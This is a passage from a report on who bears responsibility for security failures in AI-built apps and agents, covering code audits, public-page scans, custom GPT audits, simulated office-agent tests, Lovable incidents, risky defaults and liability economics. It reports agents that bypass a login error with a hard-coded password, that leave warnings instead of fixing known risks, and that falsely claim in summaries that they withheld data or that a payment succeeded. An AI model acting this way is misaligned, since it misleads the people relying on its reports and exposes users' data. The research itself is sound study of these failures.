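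These checks removed 44% of the alerts that remained after merging, so the output of an automated scanner is a poor guide by itself. Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Practice*, ran a scanner on seven of their own small prototypes and got 970 alerts, about 139 each. Deng and colleagues confirmed about six flaws per application.

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91.0%) had at least one flaw. For a random sample of this size, the margin of error gives a range of about 86% to 94%. Of the flaws, 65.77% were rated critical or high in severity. Broken access control was the most common type, with 339 flaws in 64% of the applications, and nearly four-fifths of those flaws were rated critical or high. The next most common types were injection, in which an app treats text typed by a visitor as a command (54% of applications), and failures in checking who a user is (51.5%).

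The 91% includes applications whose only flaw was minor. Deng and colleagues do not give the share with at least one severe flaw, which would be a better measure of the risk to users. The audit probably missed few flaws, since two outside specialists reviewed 20 of the projects without seeing the results and found no additional ones.

The study does not compare these applications with ones written by people, so it cannot show whether a beginner or a hired programmer would have done better. It also does not identify which builders were non-experts. Deng and colleagues chose projects by whether AI wrote the code, so the sample can include professionals who had Claude Code write everything, and it misses beginners whose Lovable apps never reached GitHub. Flaws were about equally common in the Lovable and Claude Code projects. Claude Code runs from a command line, which few beginners use, so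 the similar rates give some reason to think that the findings apply to builders with different levels of skill.

### How the flaws got in

Deng and colleagues read the code and its history to work out how each flaw arose, and sorted the causes into eight failure modes.

| Failure mode | Example | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | The agent builds the requested feature without a protection that nobody mentioned | 658 (55.5%) |
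| Demo-oriented design | The app hides login tokens with a code that anyone can reverse, which is good enough for a demonstration | 174 (14.7%) |
| Incomplete change propagation | The agent adds a check to new parts of the app but leaves 11 older parts open | 110 (9.3%) |
| Function-fix side effects | The agent gets round a login error by adding a second way in with a fixed password | 100 (8.4%) |
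| User-dependent security | The app saves copies of its database, and the user publishes them along with the code | 72 (6.1%) |
| Forgotten obligations | A note in the code says to add password checking later, and nobody does | 50 (4.2%) |
| Hallucination | The code calls an encryption function that does not exist, and the app carries on without encrypting | 13 (1.1%) |
| Insecure instructions | The project's notes tell the agent to protect a secret key with a simple letter-shifting cipher | 9 (0.8%) |

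The user gave an unsafe instruction or skipped a necessary step in only 81 cases, about 7%. That figure is probably too low, because the researchers could identify an unsafe instruction only if the project's files or comments recorded it. Most of the other flaws came from the agent's own choices. Users could have prevented many of them by asking for the missing protection, but only if they knew it existed. Deng and colleagues describe a mismatch in which the agent does most of the design while the user remains responsible for reviewing its security.

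### Repeating the same tasks

To find out what would have helped, the researchers restored the projects behind 70 of the flaws to their state just before each mistake. They asked an agent for the same feature again, three times under each of eight set-ups. The baseline set-up used OpenAI's mid-range model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and a short request of the kind a non-expert might write.

| Set-up | Runs in which the flaw returned |
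|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.7% |
| Weaker model | 39.5% |
| Stronger model | 26.2% |
| Detailed technical request | 45.7% |
| Request adds "write well-structured code" | 22.9% |
| Request adds "review your changes" | 23.8% |
| Agent has an added set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request adds "ready for production" | 11.0% |

With 210 runs per set-up, gaps of two or three points could easily be chance, so asking for tidy code or a self-review may have had no effect. The baseline rate also does not show that newer models avoid three-quarters of old mistakes. Every task in the experiment had gone wrong at least once, and agents are inconsistent. In 22% of the combinations of task and set-up, the three identical runs gave different results, so some tasks would have gone better the second time with any model.

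The last two rows matter most for the division of responsibility. Saying in the request that the code must be ready for production cut the rate by more than half, and so did a reusable set of security instructions. A tennis club secretary is unlikely to think of either, but a platform provider could add both to every request. The flaw still returned in about one run in nine, so these additions would not be enough alone. The researchers also checked only for the original flaw or a similar one, so runs that avoided it may have had other flaws.

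Detailed technical requests made the apps less secure. Deng and colleagues concluded from the agents' logs that such requests led the agents to follow the specification literally and left less room for their own judgment about security. A beginner who copies detailed instructions from a forum could end up with a less secure app than one who asks in plain words.

In 90 of the 434 runs in which the flaw returned, the agent acknowledged the risk in its notes. It often left a warning or a comment in the code instead of fixing the flaw. A programmer might act on that, but the secretary doesn't read the code. Deng and colleagues recommend that the agent not be allowed to finish the task while a risk is unresolved.

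### The Red Access scan

Red Access, an Israeli cybersecurity company, ran a broader but shallower scan for pages made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify that anyone could open, and found about 380,000. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* reports that about 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. But Red Access's own article for The Hacker News (2026) says that about 5,000 looked corporate and just over 2,000 of those held sensitive data. TechTarget's *Research shows the vibe coding security crisis CIOs can't ignore* also gives 2,000 out of 5,000, so the lower figure is probably right. That is about 0.5% of the pages found.

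Axios checked some of the apps itself and saw a shipping company's list of vessels and the ports expecting them, a health company's details of active clinical trials in the UK, a British cabinet supplier's full conversations with customers, and a Brazilian bank's internal financial information. Red Access described other material, including conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children. Some of the apps Axios saw were offline by the time it published, after the companies involved heard about them.

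These checks confirm that serious exposures exist, but not that there were 2,000. Red Access sells software that monitors what employees do in their browsers, and its article for The Hacker News ends by offering a free audit, so the company benefits if the problem looks large.

Lovable and Base44 complained that Red Access had not given them the addresses of the apps, which they needed in order to investigate. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said his company had only 24 hours before Red Access went to the press and had no list of affected users. Netlify did not reply to Axios.

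Masad also said it was "expected behavior" for public apps to be reachable on the internet, and that users could make them private with one click. Base44 added that the owners of two of the apps had deliberately made them public. Most of the 380,000 must be public on purpose. A restaurant wants strangers to find its menu, and the tennis club may well want its fixture list online. A scan can show that a page is public, but not whether its owner intended that.

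The argument is weaker for the hospital app that Red Access found, which held summaries of doctor-patient conversations. The owner may have chosen the "public" setting, or left it on, so that colleagues could open a link without an account. Researchers told Axios that some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed the setting. Many of the apps also appeared in Google's results, so a stranger could come across one without looking for it.

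### Phishing pages on the same platforms

In the same scan, Red Access found phishing sites built with Lovable that imitated Bank of America, FedEx, Trader Joe's and McDonald's to collect personal details. Lovable told Axios that it had started to review and remove them. Neither Axios nor TechTarget reports how many sites there were or how long they had been online, so it is unclear how often people use Lovable for phishing.

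A page built on one of these platforms normally sits under the platform's own domain. Companies block many phishing sites with filters that judge a page by its domain's reputation, but TechTarget points out that these pages inherit the platform's good reputation. Blocking the whole domain would also block every legitimate app on it. The platform provider is therefore best placed to remove a single page, and it can search the pages it hosts for well-known brand names next to a password box. Such a search would raise some false alarms, since a small shop may have good reason to mention FedEx on its login page.

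### Chatbots in a public store

Auditors could test custom GPTs more easily than apps, because OpenAI listed the public ones in a store and anyone could talk to them. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) describes automated tests on 1,000 of them. Those that broke OpenAI's rules included "Slot Machine Scout", which offered a gambling service, and "Anti-Communist GPT", which dealt with a political topic. All 1,000 had plenty of usage data, so the results may not apply to the many GPTs that hardly anyone used.

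A tool called GPTracker covered far more of the store, collecting more than 750,000 custom GPTs over eight months, according to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). It held automated conversations with GPTs to see how they behaved. A language model scored the conversations and people verified the results. The audit identified thousands of GPTs that broke OpenAI's policies, for instance by helping with illegal activities, producing harmful content or sending users to malicious websites. These figures don't give a reliable violation rate, because not all of the GPTs collected were necessarily tested.

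Counts like these also do not show whether OpenAI removed the offending chatbots. To find out, auditors would have to report the chatbots and check the same addresses some weeks later. GPTracker would suit this well because it collects from the store continuously.

Some chatbots also gathered more information than their users might expect. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) covers 119,274 custom GPTs and 4,592 "Actions", which let them exchange data with outside services. Nearly half of the Actions collected at least five kinds of data, and some collected passwords, which OpenAI forbids. The researchers used a language model to compare what each Action collected with its privacy policy, and judged that only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed their data collection. This method could misclassify vaguely worded policies, but a modest error rate would not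 explain a figure this low.

Actions from third parties collected about 6% more data on average than those from the chatbot's own maker. A letting agent who adds another company's booking service to a chatbot for tenants may therefore be passing on tenants' details without knowing what that company keeps, while the tenants see the letting agent's name on the chatbot.

### Agents with ordinary office tasks

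Outsiders cannot inspect most workplace agents because they operate inside a company's email and files, so the government AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea built realistic imitations to study. The institutes' paper, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), describes 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming new employees, handling a refund and booking a flight. The tasks involved no attacker, and a separate language model played the person the agent was dealing with.

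The institutes tested three unnamed large models. Each model attempted each task ten times in each institute's own test system, for 720 runs in all. A language model graded every run against a list of yes/no criteria, some about doing the task correctly and some about handling data safely. People checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the grader on more than 95% of the criteria.

None of the three models was fully correct and safe throughout. Combining the two institutes' counts, and leaving out the 17 runs that hit a limit before finishing, gives these results:

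| Model | Fully correct | Fully safe with data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 49% | 18% |
| B | 58% | 79% | 40% |
| C | 52% | 45% | 22% |

The "fully safe" column also leaves out the few runs that never reached a point where data could have been exposed. Most runs met most of the criteria, so those that failed usually missed only one or two. But missing even one can be serious, as in a task where the agent had to send all attendees a summary of a meeting, and the notes included an internal reminder to consider suing the other company.

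In another task, a pushy customer with a late order demanded the supplier's name and the price it charged. In Singapore's runs, two of the models completed the task every time, but none of those runs was fully safe. Model B withheld the protected information in every run. The choice of model matters in this task, and on many platforms the provider makes that choice.

The results also depended on the test system. On Singapore's six tasks, 58% of Model B's runs were both correct and safe in Singapore's system, compared with 35% in Korea's, even though the two institutes had agreed on the scenarios and criteria. Model B handled data most safely in both systems, so the ranking is more dependable than the percentages.

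An agent's report of its own work can also be false. In one refund case, the agent noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal the company's internal risk flags, then included them in its message to the customer and said in its closing summary that it had not disclosed them. In a flight-booking run, the agent reported that the payment had gone through, although its browser had never shown this, and added the flights to the calendar. A small firm that reads only the summaries would think that both jobs had gone well. To check them, it would need the record of what the agent sent and saw, so a platform provider would help its customers by showing them that record.

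Specialists set up these agents and, in tasks such as the refund, gave them written rules about what to disclose. Agents set up by non-experts may do worse, since a business may never write such rules. The institutes also deliberately gave the agents access to more data than each task needed. Deployers often do the same by accident. Tom Levi of the security company CYE told TechTarget that people may connect an entire folder to a tool that needs only five fields. A deployer can fix this without technical knowledge by giving the agent access only to the files it needs, so that it can't reveal the others.

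### What each method can see

Each audit would have produced a different result for the tennis club's app, which has a login page and an unprotected database. Red Access would have found the login page and probably moved on. A scan like Palmer's would have found the open database table. Deng and colleagues would have found it too, but only if the secretary had put the code on GitHub, which is unlikely.

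| Method | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scan of public pages | Pages that anyone can open and that appear to hold sensitive data | Data behind a login page that the database still gives to strangers |
| Requests to databases | Tables that answer a stranger | Other kinds of flaw, and whether the data in the table is private |
| Code audit with test requests | Flaws that reviewers judge exploitable | Apps whose code is not public |
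| Conversations with chatbots in a store | Chatbots that break the platform's rules during the test | Private chatbots, and bad answers to questions that nobody asked |
| Simulated office tasks | Mistakes with data that the testers planted | The instructions and files that real deployers give their agents |

This explains most of the gap between 91% and 0.5%. The 91% figure counts any exploitable flaw, including minor ones, in applications whose code the researchers could read. The 0.5% figure counts only corporate apps that showed sensitive data to any visitor, as a share of everything the scan found, and that total counts a restaurant's menu the same as a hospital's app. Neither figure measures how many people took data from these apps. Finding that out would require the access logs, which the platform provider or the company running the database usually holds.

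A platform provider could produce a much better estimate than any outsider. It could draw 1,000 live apps at random, test whether a stranger can read each table, and ask the owners which tables they meant to make public and whether they can code. If 10% of the apps were exposed, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, and the provider would know which owners to warn.

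## Platform rules, contracts and default settings

The platform provider decides in advance which safety tasks it will do and which it will leave to its customers, and sets out this division in guidance, usage policies and contracts. The product's default settings also divide these tasks, but not always in the same way.

### Microsoft's three layers

In its guidance on shared responsibility, Microsoft splits an AI system into three layers. The platform layer is the model, the machines it runs on and the filters for harmful requests and answers. The application layer is the program around the model, which controls what text the model receives, which documents it can consult and which other software it can operate. The usage layer covers who may log in, what data they may enter and how much training they have had.

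Microsoft's general rule is that whoever performs a task is responsible for its security. The line therefore moves with what the customer buys:

| What the customer buys | Platform layer | Application layer | Usage layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finished assistant, such as Copilot | Microsoft | Microsoft | Customer |
| A service for building on a ready-made model, such as Azure OpenAI | Microsoft | Customer | Customer |
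| Rented computers on which the customer runs its own model | Customer, apart from the machines | Customer | Customer |

The boundaries are less neat in practice than in the table, because a provider can also give customers some of the controls in its own layers. But the table shows how much more work customers take on when they build an assistant instead of using a finished one. A letting agent who gives staff a finished assistant has to decide who can open which tenants' files. If the agent builds a chatbot for tenants on Azure OpenAI, the agent must also stop tenants from wording messages to extract another tenant's file. Microsoft sells a filter that helps with this, but the customer has to know to add it.

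Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished products, because these require the least expertise, and to build custom models only if they have deep knowledge of data science, security and privacy, which few non-expert deployers would have.

App builders such as Lovable do not fit the table well. The customer describes the app and Lovable does most of the rest. Under Microsoft's rule, Lovable would therefore be responsible for most of the application layer, but Lovable's contract puts that responsibility on the customer.

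### What builders agree to

Under Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026), the customer is "solely responsible" for reviewing and validating the AI's output. Customers may not use that output in medical, legal, financial or safety-critical settings without appropriate review. They may not upload payment card numbers, government identifiers, biometric data or health information protected by US law unless their plan or a separate agreement allows it. Lovable supplies everything "as is" and does not promise that it is secure.

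Lovable also caps its total liability, as far as the law allows, at what the customer paid in the 12 months before the claim. If the tennis club pays $25 a month, the most it can recover is $300. A club on the free plan could recover nothing. The December 2024 version of OpenAI's terms for individual American users had a similar cap, but with a minimum of $100.

Under the indemnity, the customer promises to cover Lovable's losses from claims that arise from the customer's failure to obey the law or from any content or data the customer provides. If members sued Lovable over their exposed phone numbers, Lovable could ask the club to pay its legal costs. It is less clear whether the indemnity covers claims about faulty code. Lovable counts apps built on its platform as customer data, but the club could argue that it did not "provide" a program that Lovable's AI wrote. Some statutes also void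 certain indemnities.

Lovable may suspend an account without notice if it reasonably believes that the customer has seriously broken the terms, or if it needs to deal with a security risk. This lets it take down a fake bank login page within minutes, but the club could also suddenly lose its bookings because of a mistaken report.

Customers may have to follow more than one company's rules. If the club adds a chatbot through Lovable's gateway to outside models, it must also obey the model supplier's terms, which can be more specific about high-stakes uses. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 banned automated high-stakes decisions in areas such as housing, employment and credit without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 went further for consumer-facing uses in fields such as law, health care and insurance, requiring a qualified professional to review the output before it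 reached anyone and the deployer to disclose the use of AI. Lovable's phrase "appropriate review" does not specify who should do the review.

A non-expert could carry out some of these duties but not others:

| Duty | Could the club secretary do it? |
|---|---|
| Have a lawful reason to hold members' data | Yes, the club needs one for a paper list too |
| Keep card numbers and identity documents out of the app | Yes, once someone has pointed out the rule |
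| Have a professional review high-stakes output | Yes, if the organisation has one, as a dental practice does |
| Pay for an outside security review | Yes, but it may cost more than the app is worth to the club |
| Review and test the AI's code | No |
| Check the database's access rules | Not without help |

The duties a non-expert can manage mostly concern the data and its use. Reviewing the code is the duty that would have prevented the tennis club's exposure, and the secretary has no good substitute for it. Testing the app by opening it without logging in would show only the login page, not the open database behind it.

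Lovable gives mixed messages about users' responsibility for security. When announcing its current security tools, Lovable (2026) told solo builders, "You don't need to know what RLS [row-level security] policies are." But in its documentation, it tells users to review those policies often and reminds them that they remain responsible for their app's security.

### The disputed record of 2025

Lovable and its critics first argued about this division in 2025, over the open databases that Palmer found. Palmer scanned 1,645 projects on Lovable's showcase page and found open endpoints in 170, about one in ten. The scan covered only home pages, so it may have missed others. Showcased projects may also be more polished than most, so the rate for all Lovable apps could be higher.

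Palmer and Kody Low, who worked with him on the discovery, were employees of Replit, a competitor of Lovable, so they had a commercial reason to publicise the flaw. However, an engineer at Palantir found it independently in April 2025. Lovable formally objected that its customers accepted responsibility for their apps' data, but did not deny in that objection that strangers could read the tables. Because of the objection, the flaw is labelled "Disputed" in the official record, NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025).

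That objection has large practical consequences because it affects who has to fix the flaw. If the flaw is in Lovable, one company has to fix it, but if it is in the apps, there were 170 separate faults with 170 owners. Most of those owners did not know they had anything to fix, and nobody had a duty to deal with the common cause.

Lovable acknowledged Palmer's first email on March 24 and released a security scanner a month later. According to Palmer, the scanner checked only whether a table had any access rule, so a table whose rule allowed everyone access would pass. In late May, Palmer returned to the site where he had first noticed the problem. The site now applied its access rules to logged-in users, but a request with the proof of login removed bypassed them. He added a record marked "paid" to the site's database without paying anything. Palmer says that a Lovable employee maintained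 this site, which would mean that someone at the company had trouble with a task Lovable was leaving to its customers.

### An app with its login check reversed

The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* (2026) describes a case from February 2026. Taimur Khan, a technology entrepreneur, found 16 flaws, six of them critical, in a teaching app that Lovable hosted. The worst was a login check that worked backwards, giving strangers full access and blocking people who had logged in. The app exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts from universities such as UC Berkeley. Khan reported the flaws to Lovable's support team, which closed his ticket without replying.

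Lovable held that users are responsible for dealing with security issues before they publish, according to SC Media's *Lovable platform faces scrutiny over app vulnerabilities and data leak*. In the case the article covers, the fault was in the app's own code, but Lovable had featured the app on its Discover page, where it had more than 100,000 views. Even if a provider cannot study every app its customers make, it can check the few it promotes, which are likely to attract the most users.

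### Lovable's own flaw

In the third case, the fault was in Lovable's own systems. On April 20, 2026, an anonymous researcher reported that anyone with a free account could read other customers' source code, database passwords and conversations with Lovable's AI. The researcher had first reported the problem on March 3, 48 days earlier.

Lovable first responded, "We did not suffer a data breach", according to *Lovable denies mass data breach* (Dharampal-Hornby, 2026). Lovable blamed unclear documentation of what "public" meant, then said later that day that this reply had not properly addressed its mistake.

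The Stack's *Lovable spews user data, says chats were meant to be publicly accessible* (2026) gives a later, fuller account. Lovable had modelled its "public" setting on GitHub, where a public project is open to everyone, so strangers could see a project's code and chat as well as the finished app. Many users thought the setting applied only to the app. Lovable began changing the settings in May 2025, and by December new projects and their chats were private by default. In February 2026, while reorganising its permissions, it accidentally made the chats of public projects readable again. HackerOne, which handled security reports for Lovable, closed reports about this because its staff thought the access was intended.

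Lovable explained the "public" setting badly, but a customer who understood it could have picked "private". The February change was an error in Lovable's own software that no customer could have prevented or repaired.

The flaw also made a customer's mistake more serious. The Next Web reports that the code of one project, for a Danish non-profit called Connected Women in AI, contained the password to its database, which held names, job titles and payment IDs. Putting a password in code is bad practice, but strangers could find this one only because Lovable let them read the code.

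The three cases divide up as follows:

| Case | Where the fault was | What the customer could have done | What Lovable could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open databases, 2025 | Access rules in customers' databases | Checked the rules, with expert help | Closed tables by default, or tested whether the rules worked |
| Teaching app, February 2026 | One app's code | Tested the login check or hired a reviewer | Checked the app before featuring it |
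| Readable code and chats, April 2026 | Lovable's permission system | Chosen "private", if they understood the setting | Fixed the fault when the first report arrived |

News reports often list all three as Lovable security incidents, which misleadingly makes the company look uniquely careless. Lovable's defense that customers accepted responsibility is partly valid in the first two cases but not in the third.

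### Scans before publishing

Since June 1, 2026, Lovable has automatically scanned every app before publication. The scan takes 10 to 15 seconds. According to Lovable's documentation, the scan flags tables with no row-level rules and rules that let everyone in, which the 2025 scanner missed. It also looks for outside packages with known security problems.

The automatic scan does not read the app's own code, so it would probably have missed the reversed login check in the teaching app. Lovable's more thorough scan does read the code. It is free and takes two to four minutes, but builders have to start it themselves, and only Enterprise customers can schedule it. Both scans could also miss the tennis club's problem, because a rule that lets any registered user read the whole membership list does not quite let "everyone" in, even though anyone can register.

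If the automatic scan finds a critical problem, the builder sees a warning and can either ask Lovable to fix the problem or publish anyway. Administrators can block publishing in these cases, but the block is on by default only for new Enterprise workspaces. The default therefore protects companies with their own security staff but leaves non-experts, such as a club secretary, with only a warning.

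Repairs can also cost money. Each Lovable account has ten free fixes, and each becomes available again 24 hours after use. Lovable can also fix some problems automatically as people build, but this is off by default and uses the customer's paid credits. Since most of the flaws in the audit by Deng and colleagues came from the AI's choices, customers may be paying to repair the platform's mistakes.

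Another feature, "security memory", records how the user responds to warnings so that the scanner repeats fewer of them. Lovable says this cut ignored findings by about 20% in its own tests. It should help a developer who dismisses false alarms, but a secretary who dismisses a warning because they don't understand it may cause the scanner to stop showing it.

Replit says its software blocks malicious packages before they download, but for most other problems it has a scanning agent and a "Review security" button in the publishing window. Blocking makes sense for malicious packages because the provider can be nearly certain that the deployer doesn't want them. Access rules are harder because some database tables should be open.

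It is too early to tell how well Lovable's new scan works. In November 2026, the Hamburg security firm Crissy Field reported 24,664 Lovable sites that sent database entries to visitors who had not logged in, about 30% of them containing email addresses. Cornelißen (2026), in *Lovable-Apps*, notes that some of those addresses were public contacts or test data, and that Crissy Field sells security reviews. The sites came from web archives covering December 2025 to September 2026, so many may predate the scan.

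### Two older defaults

Two cases that predate the current generation of AI show what happens when a provider keeps a risky default and tells customers to change it.

Microsoft's Power Apps portals, which did not use AI, let people build websites on top of a database without writing code. A builder could switch on a feed that let other software read a list. Microsoft's documentation explained that anyone on the internet could read the list unless the builder also switched on table permissions. In August 2021 the security company UpGuard reported that 47 organisations had exposed 38 million records this way, including vaccination appointments and job applicants' Social Security numbers. The organisations included American Airlines, Ford, several American state and city bodies, and Microsoft itself.

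Microsoft at first closed UpGuard's report because the product was working as designed. It later turned table permissions on by default for new portals and released a tool for checking existing ones.

The other case concerns Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching service. It gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold, which was 80% unless the customer changed it. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used the default to compare the 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos, and Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon replied that police should use a threshold of at least 95%, and soon raised that to 99%. It said its own test at 99%, against 850,000 faces, had produced no false matches.

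Amazon did not raise the default threshold in response. In 2019 the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an early police customer, told Gizmodo that it did not set or use a threshold. Amazon suspended police use of the service for a year in June 2020 and extended the suspension indefinitely in 2021.

The ACLU's figures show why an 80% threshold could not suit every customer. The test involved about 13.4 million comparisons (535 × 25,000) and produced roughly two false matches per million. At that rate, a search of 850,000 photos would return an average of 1.8 wrong people per face submitted. A fan site that tags photos of 50 film stars could use the same setting with almost no false matches. Amazon could have suggested a threshold to each customer, because its software records how many faces the customer has stored and Amazon could ask what the matches are for.

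These cases are good evidence that customers leave risky defaults unchanged, even when they are large organisations with IT departments and the advice is public. They are weaker evidence that a safer default reduces harm. UpGuard counted the exposed records before Microsoft changed the setting, so its figures do not show how many exposures the new default prevented.

The April 2026 disclosure comes closer to a direct comparison. The researcher sent the same request about two projects by one developer. Lovable's server refused the request for the project created that month, but returned all the code of the older one, which the developer had edited ten days earlier. This is only one pair of projects, but the difference came from the server and did not depend on the developer noticing anything.

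### New projects and old ones

Lovable's fix missed the older project because it applied only to new projects. Microsoft's change to Power Apps had the same limit, and so does a recent change at Supabase, which supplies the databases behind many Lovable apps.

Until 2026, a new table in a Supabase project's main area was automatically reachable through the interface that browsers use to fetch data. Supabase's *Tables not exposed to Data and GraphQL API automatically* (2026) announced that new tables would be closed by default. The change took effect for new projects on May 30 and was due to reach existing projects on October 30. In an existing project, it covers only tables created afterwards, and Cornelißen points out that tables already open stay open.

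Providers have a reason to leave old projects alone. If Supabase closed every existing table to the public overnight, working apps such as restaurants' online menus would fail. A deadline would be a reasonable compromise. The provider could tell each owner which tables strangers can read, ask whether that is intended, and close the tables of anyone who hasn't answered within a month or two. Some legitimate apps would still break, but their owners would notice and could reopen the tables, while the owner of an exposed membership list may never notice the exposure.

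The main advantage of closed defaults is that their failures are easier to notice than those of open defaults. When a table is closed by mistake, the page is blank and the builder asks why. However, as with the club's calendar, the AI may restore the missing data by opening the table to everyone. An app-building tool could also add the opening command to every table it creates, and Supabase's new default would then protect none of those tables. The provider therefore has to make the repair safe as well as the default.

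Supabase said it would introduce the change gradually over several weeks to monitor its impact. If it chose at random which new projects got the closed default early, it could measure the default's effect by comparing the share of private tables that strangers could read in each group. Lovable could run the same kind of experiment with its publishing block. It presumably already knows how many people see a critical warning and publish anyway.

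### Who should choose "public"

The platforms' best argument, which Replit and Base44 made in reply to Red Access, is that customers need control because many want their apps to be public. Blocking publication after every alert would stop many harmless apps, and customers might move to a platform with fewer checks.

The researchers reply that people can only control settings they understand. Palmer wants platforms to be secure by default instead of shifting the whole burden to users. Dor Zvi, chief executive of Red Access, told Axios, "I don't think it's feasible to educate the whole world around security". His mother, he said, builds apps with Lovable and is unlikely to think about which roles should have access to what. Red Access profits from this view, but Lovable's "public" setting supports it. GitHub's users are mostly programmers who expect a public project to include its code, but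 the same word misled Lovable's customers.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating a whole app as either public or private. A restaurant needs strangers to see its menu, but not its table of bookings with names and phone numbers. The argument for letting builders control access is strong for pages but weak for tables like that one. Software can recognise columns of names, phone numbers and email addresses fairly well, so a platform could keep tables with such columns private and let the builder decide who sees the rest.

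Some personal data should still be public, such as the names on a club's results page. For these cases, the platform could ask a question that needs no technical knowledge, like "Should people who aren't members be able to see members' phone numbers?" It would ask only about tables with personal data, because a secretary who has to answer 30 questions will start clicking yes without thinking. A builder who answers wrongly has made a real choice, so it is much fairer to hold them responsible for that than for a rule they never knew existed.

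## Economic models of who should bear the cost

Economists judge a liability rule by what it leads people to do. Someone who has to pay for the harm they cause has a reason to prevent it, as long as prevention costs less than the payments it avoids. By this standard, the best rule minimizes the combined cost of precautions and the harm that still happens. Whether it is fair to charge a non-expert deployer, such as a tennis club, is a separate question.

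### The cheapest precaution

Suppose each deployer on a platform has a 1% chance per year of causing a 50,000-euro harm to other people, for example by exposing their records. The average harm is 500 euros a year per deployer. A safer default setting halves the chance and costs the provider 20 euros per deployer. An expert hired by the deployer also halves it, but charges 2,000 euros. Either precaution prevents an average of 250 euros of harm, so only the default is worth its cost.

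Economists call the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply the least-cost avoider. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Who Moderates the Moderators?* explains that the law sometimes makes intermediaries pay for harm that others cause because the intermediaries are best placed to prevent it. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic analyses of AI tend to find that developers are the least-cost avoiders. But the least-cost avoider depends on the failure; a club secretary who deploys an app, for example, can leave members' phone numbers out of it at almost no cost.

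If the law makes only the deployer liable, the deployer will not hire the expert, because that costs 2,000 euros and would save only 250. The law then changes who pays for the harm without reducing it. The market may not solve this either. A deployer who understood the risk would pay up to 250 euros more for a platform with the safer default, but few non-experts can tell which of two app builders has safer settings, so a provider that spends the 20 euros on the safer default may not win any customers.

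### Deployers who cannot pay

Suppose the deployer has only 10,000 euros. If a court orders it to pay 50,000, the victim will get only 10,000. The deployer's expected payment is therefore 100 euros a year, and halving the risk saves it 50. It would still buy the default for 20 euros if it understood the offer, but it would turn down a precaution that costs 100 euros and prevents 250 euros of harm. If it had less than 4,000 euros, it would not buy the default either.

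*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) was the first formal analysis of "judgment-proof" parties, which cannot pay all that they owe. Such parties take too little care and engage in too many risky activities. For example, an app worth 150 euros a year to its owner looks worth building if the owner expects to pay 100 euros a year in damages, even though the average harm to others is 500 euros a year.

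*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds the same problem in start-ups that sell automated legal help. These companies have few assets but can serve thousands of people, so one systematic error could cost far more than the company owns. Many also limit their liability by contract. The deployer in the example bears a fifth of the harm. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a deployer's spending on checks falls to nothing as that share approaches zero.

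Shavell (2005) examines two remedies, minimum assets and compulsory insurance. Requiring deployers to hold at least 50,000 euros in assets would restore their incentive to use the safer default, but it would also stop most tennis clubs from having an app. An insurer that covered the whole harm would have to charge about 500 euros without the safer default and 250 with it, so a deployer that used the default would again receive the full saving. This works only if the insurer can tell which deployers use the default.

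These arguments concern harm to other people. A lender whose model leaks loses its own money on bad loans, so it has a reason to be careful even without liability. But the club's members bear most of the harm if their phone numbers get out.

### A check that only the deployer can make

On the figures so far, making the provider pay for everything looks best. But some precautions depend on the deployer, such as answering "Is this column known before the decision?" Suppose a careful answer takes 20 euros' worth of the deployer's time and halves the remaining risk. With the default in place, the chance of harm falls from 0.5% to 0.25%, which reduces expected harm by another 125 euros.

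If the provider pays for all harm, the deployer saves nothing by spending 20 euros on the check, so it has no financial reason to do so. The table compares four rules for a deployer with 10,000 euros, under the assumptions that every deployer pays the same fee and none can buy the default separately.

| Who pays for the 50,000-euro harm | Default on? | Check made? | Precautions plus average harm |
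|---|---|---|---|
| Neither party | No | No | 500 euros |
| Provider pays it all | Yes | No | 270 euros |
| Deployer owes it all, can pay 10,000 | No | Yes | 270 euros |
| Provider pays 40,000, deployer 10,000 | Yes | Yes | 165 euros |

Under the shared rule, the check saves the deployer 25 euros and the default saves the provider 100, so each spends the 20 euros its precaution costs. Ordering the deployer to pay the full 50,000 would not make it more careful, because it can never pay more than 10,000. If it could pay in full, any split that gave each party between 16% and 84% of the liability would lead both to take their precautions.

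*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the general principle that if several parties can reduce a harm, any party with nothing to lose under the rules will do too little to prevent it. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) likewise proposes joint liability for developers and deployers of systems that keep learning from their users, but a deployer who adapts an open model would be the first to pay.

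A deployer can also be made liable only if it was careless. Under strict liability, it pays whether or not it made the check, so the check saves it only 25 of the 50 euros it would expect to pay. If a deployer that made the check owed nothing, the check would save it all 50 euros. The check would be worth making for a deployer with as little as 4,000 euros, compared with 8,000 under strict liability.

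Under a carelessness rule, a court must find out what the deployer did. *Acting with AI* (2026), which favours fault-based liability, warns against treating missing evidence as neutral when the developer or deployer controlled the logs. A platform provider could record each question it asked the deployer and each answer it got. The record would not show whether the answers were correct, and a careful deployer can still end up with a leaking model.

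### Customers who mean harm

People who make fake bank pages will not run safety checks. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform that charges firms a fee and can spend money on finding and blocking the harmful ones. When it blocks a harmful firm, the platform loses the fee, p, but saves the compensation it would have owed, which on average is the chance of harm, θ, times the platform's share of the damages, w. The platform therefore has a reason to search only if θw is greater than p.

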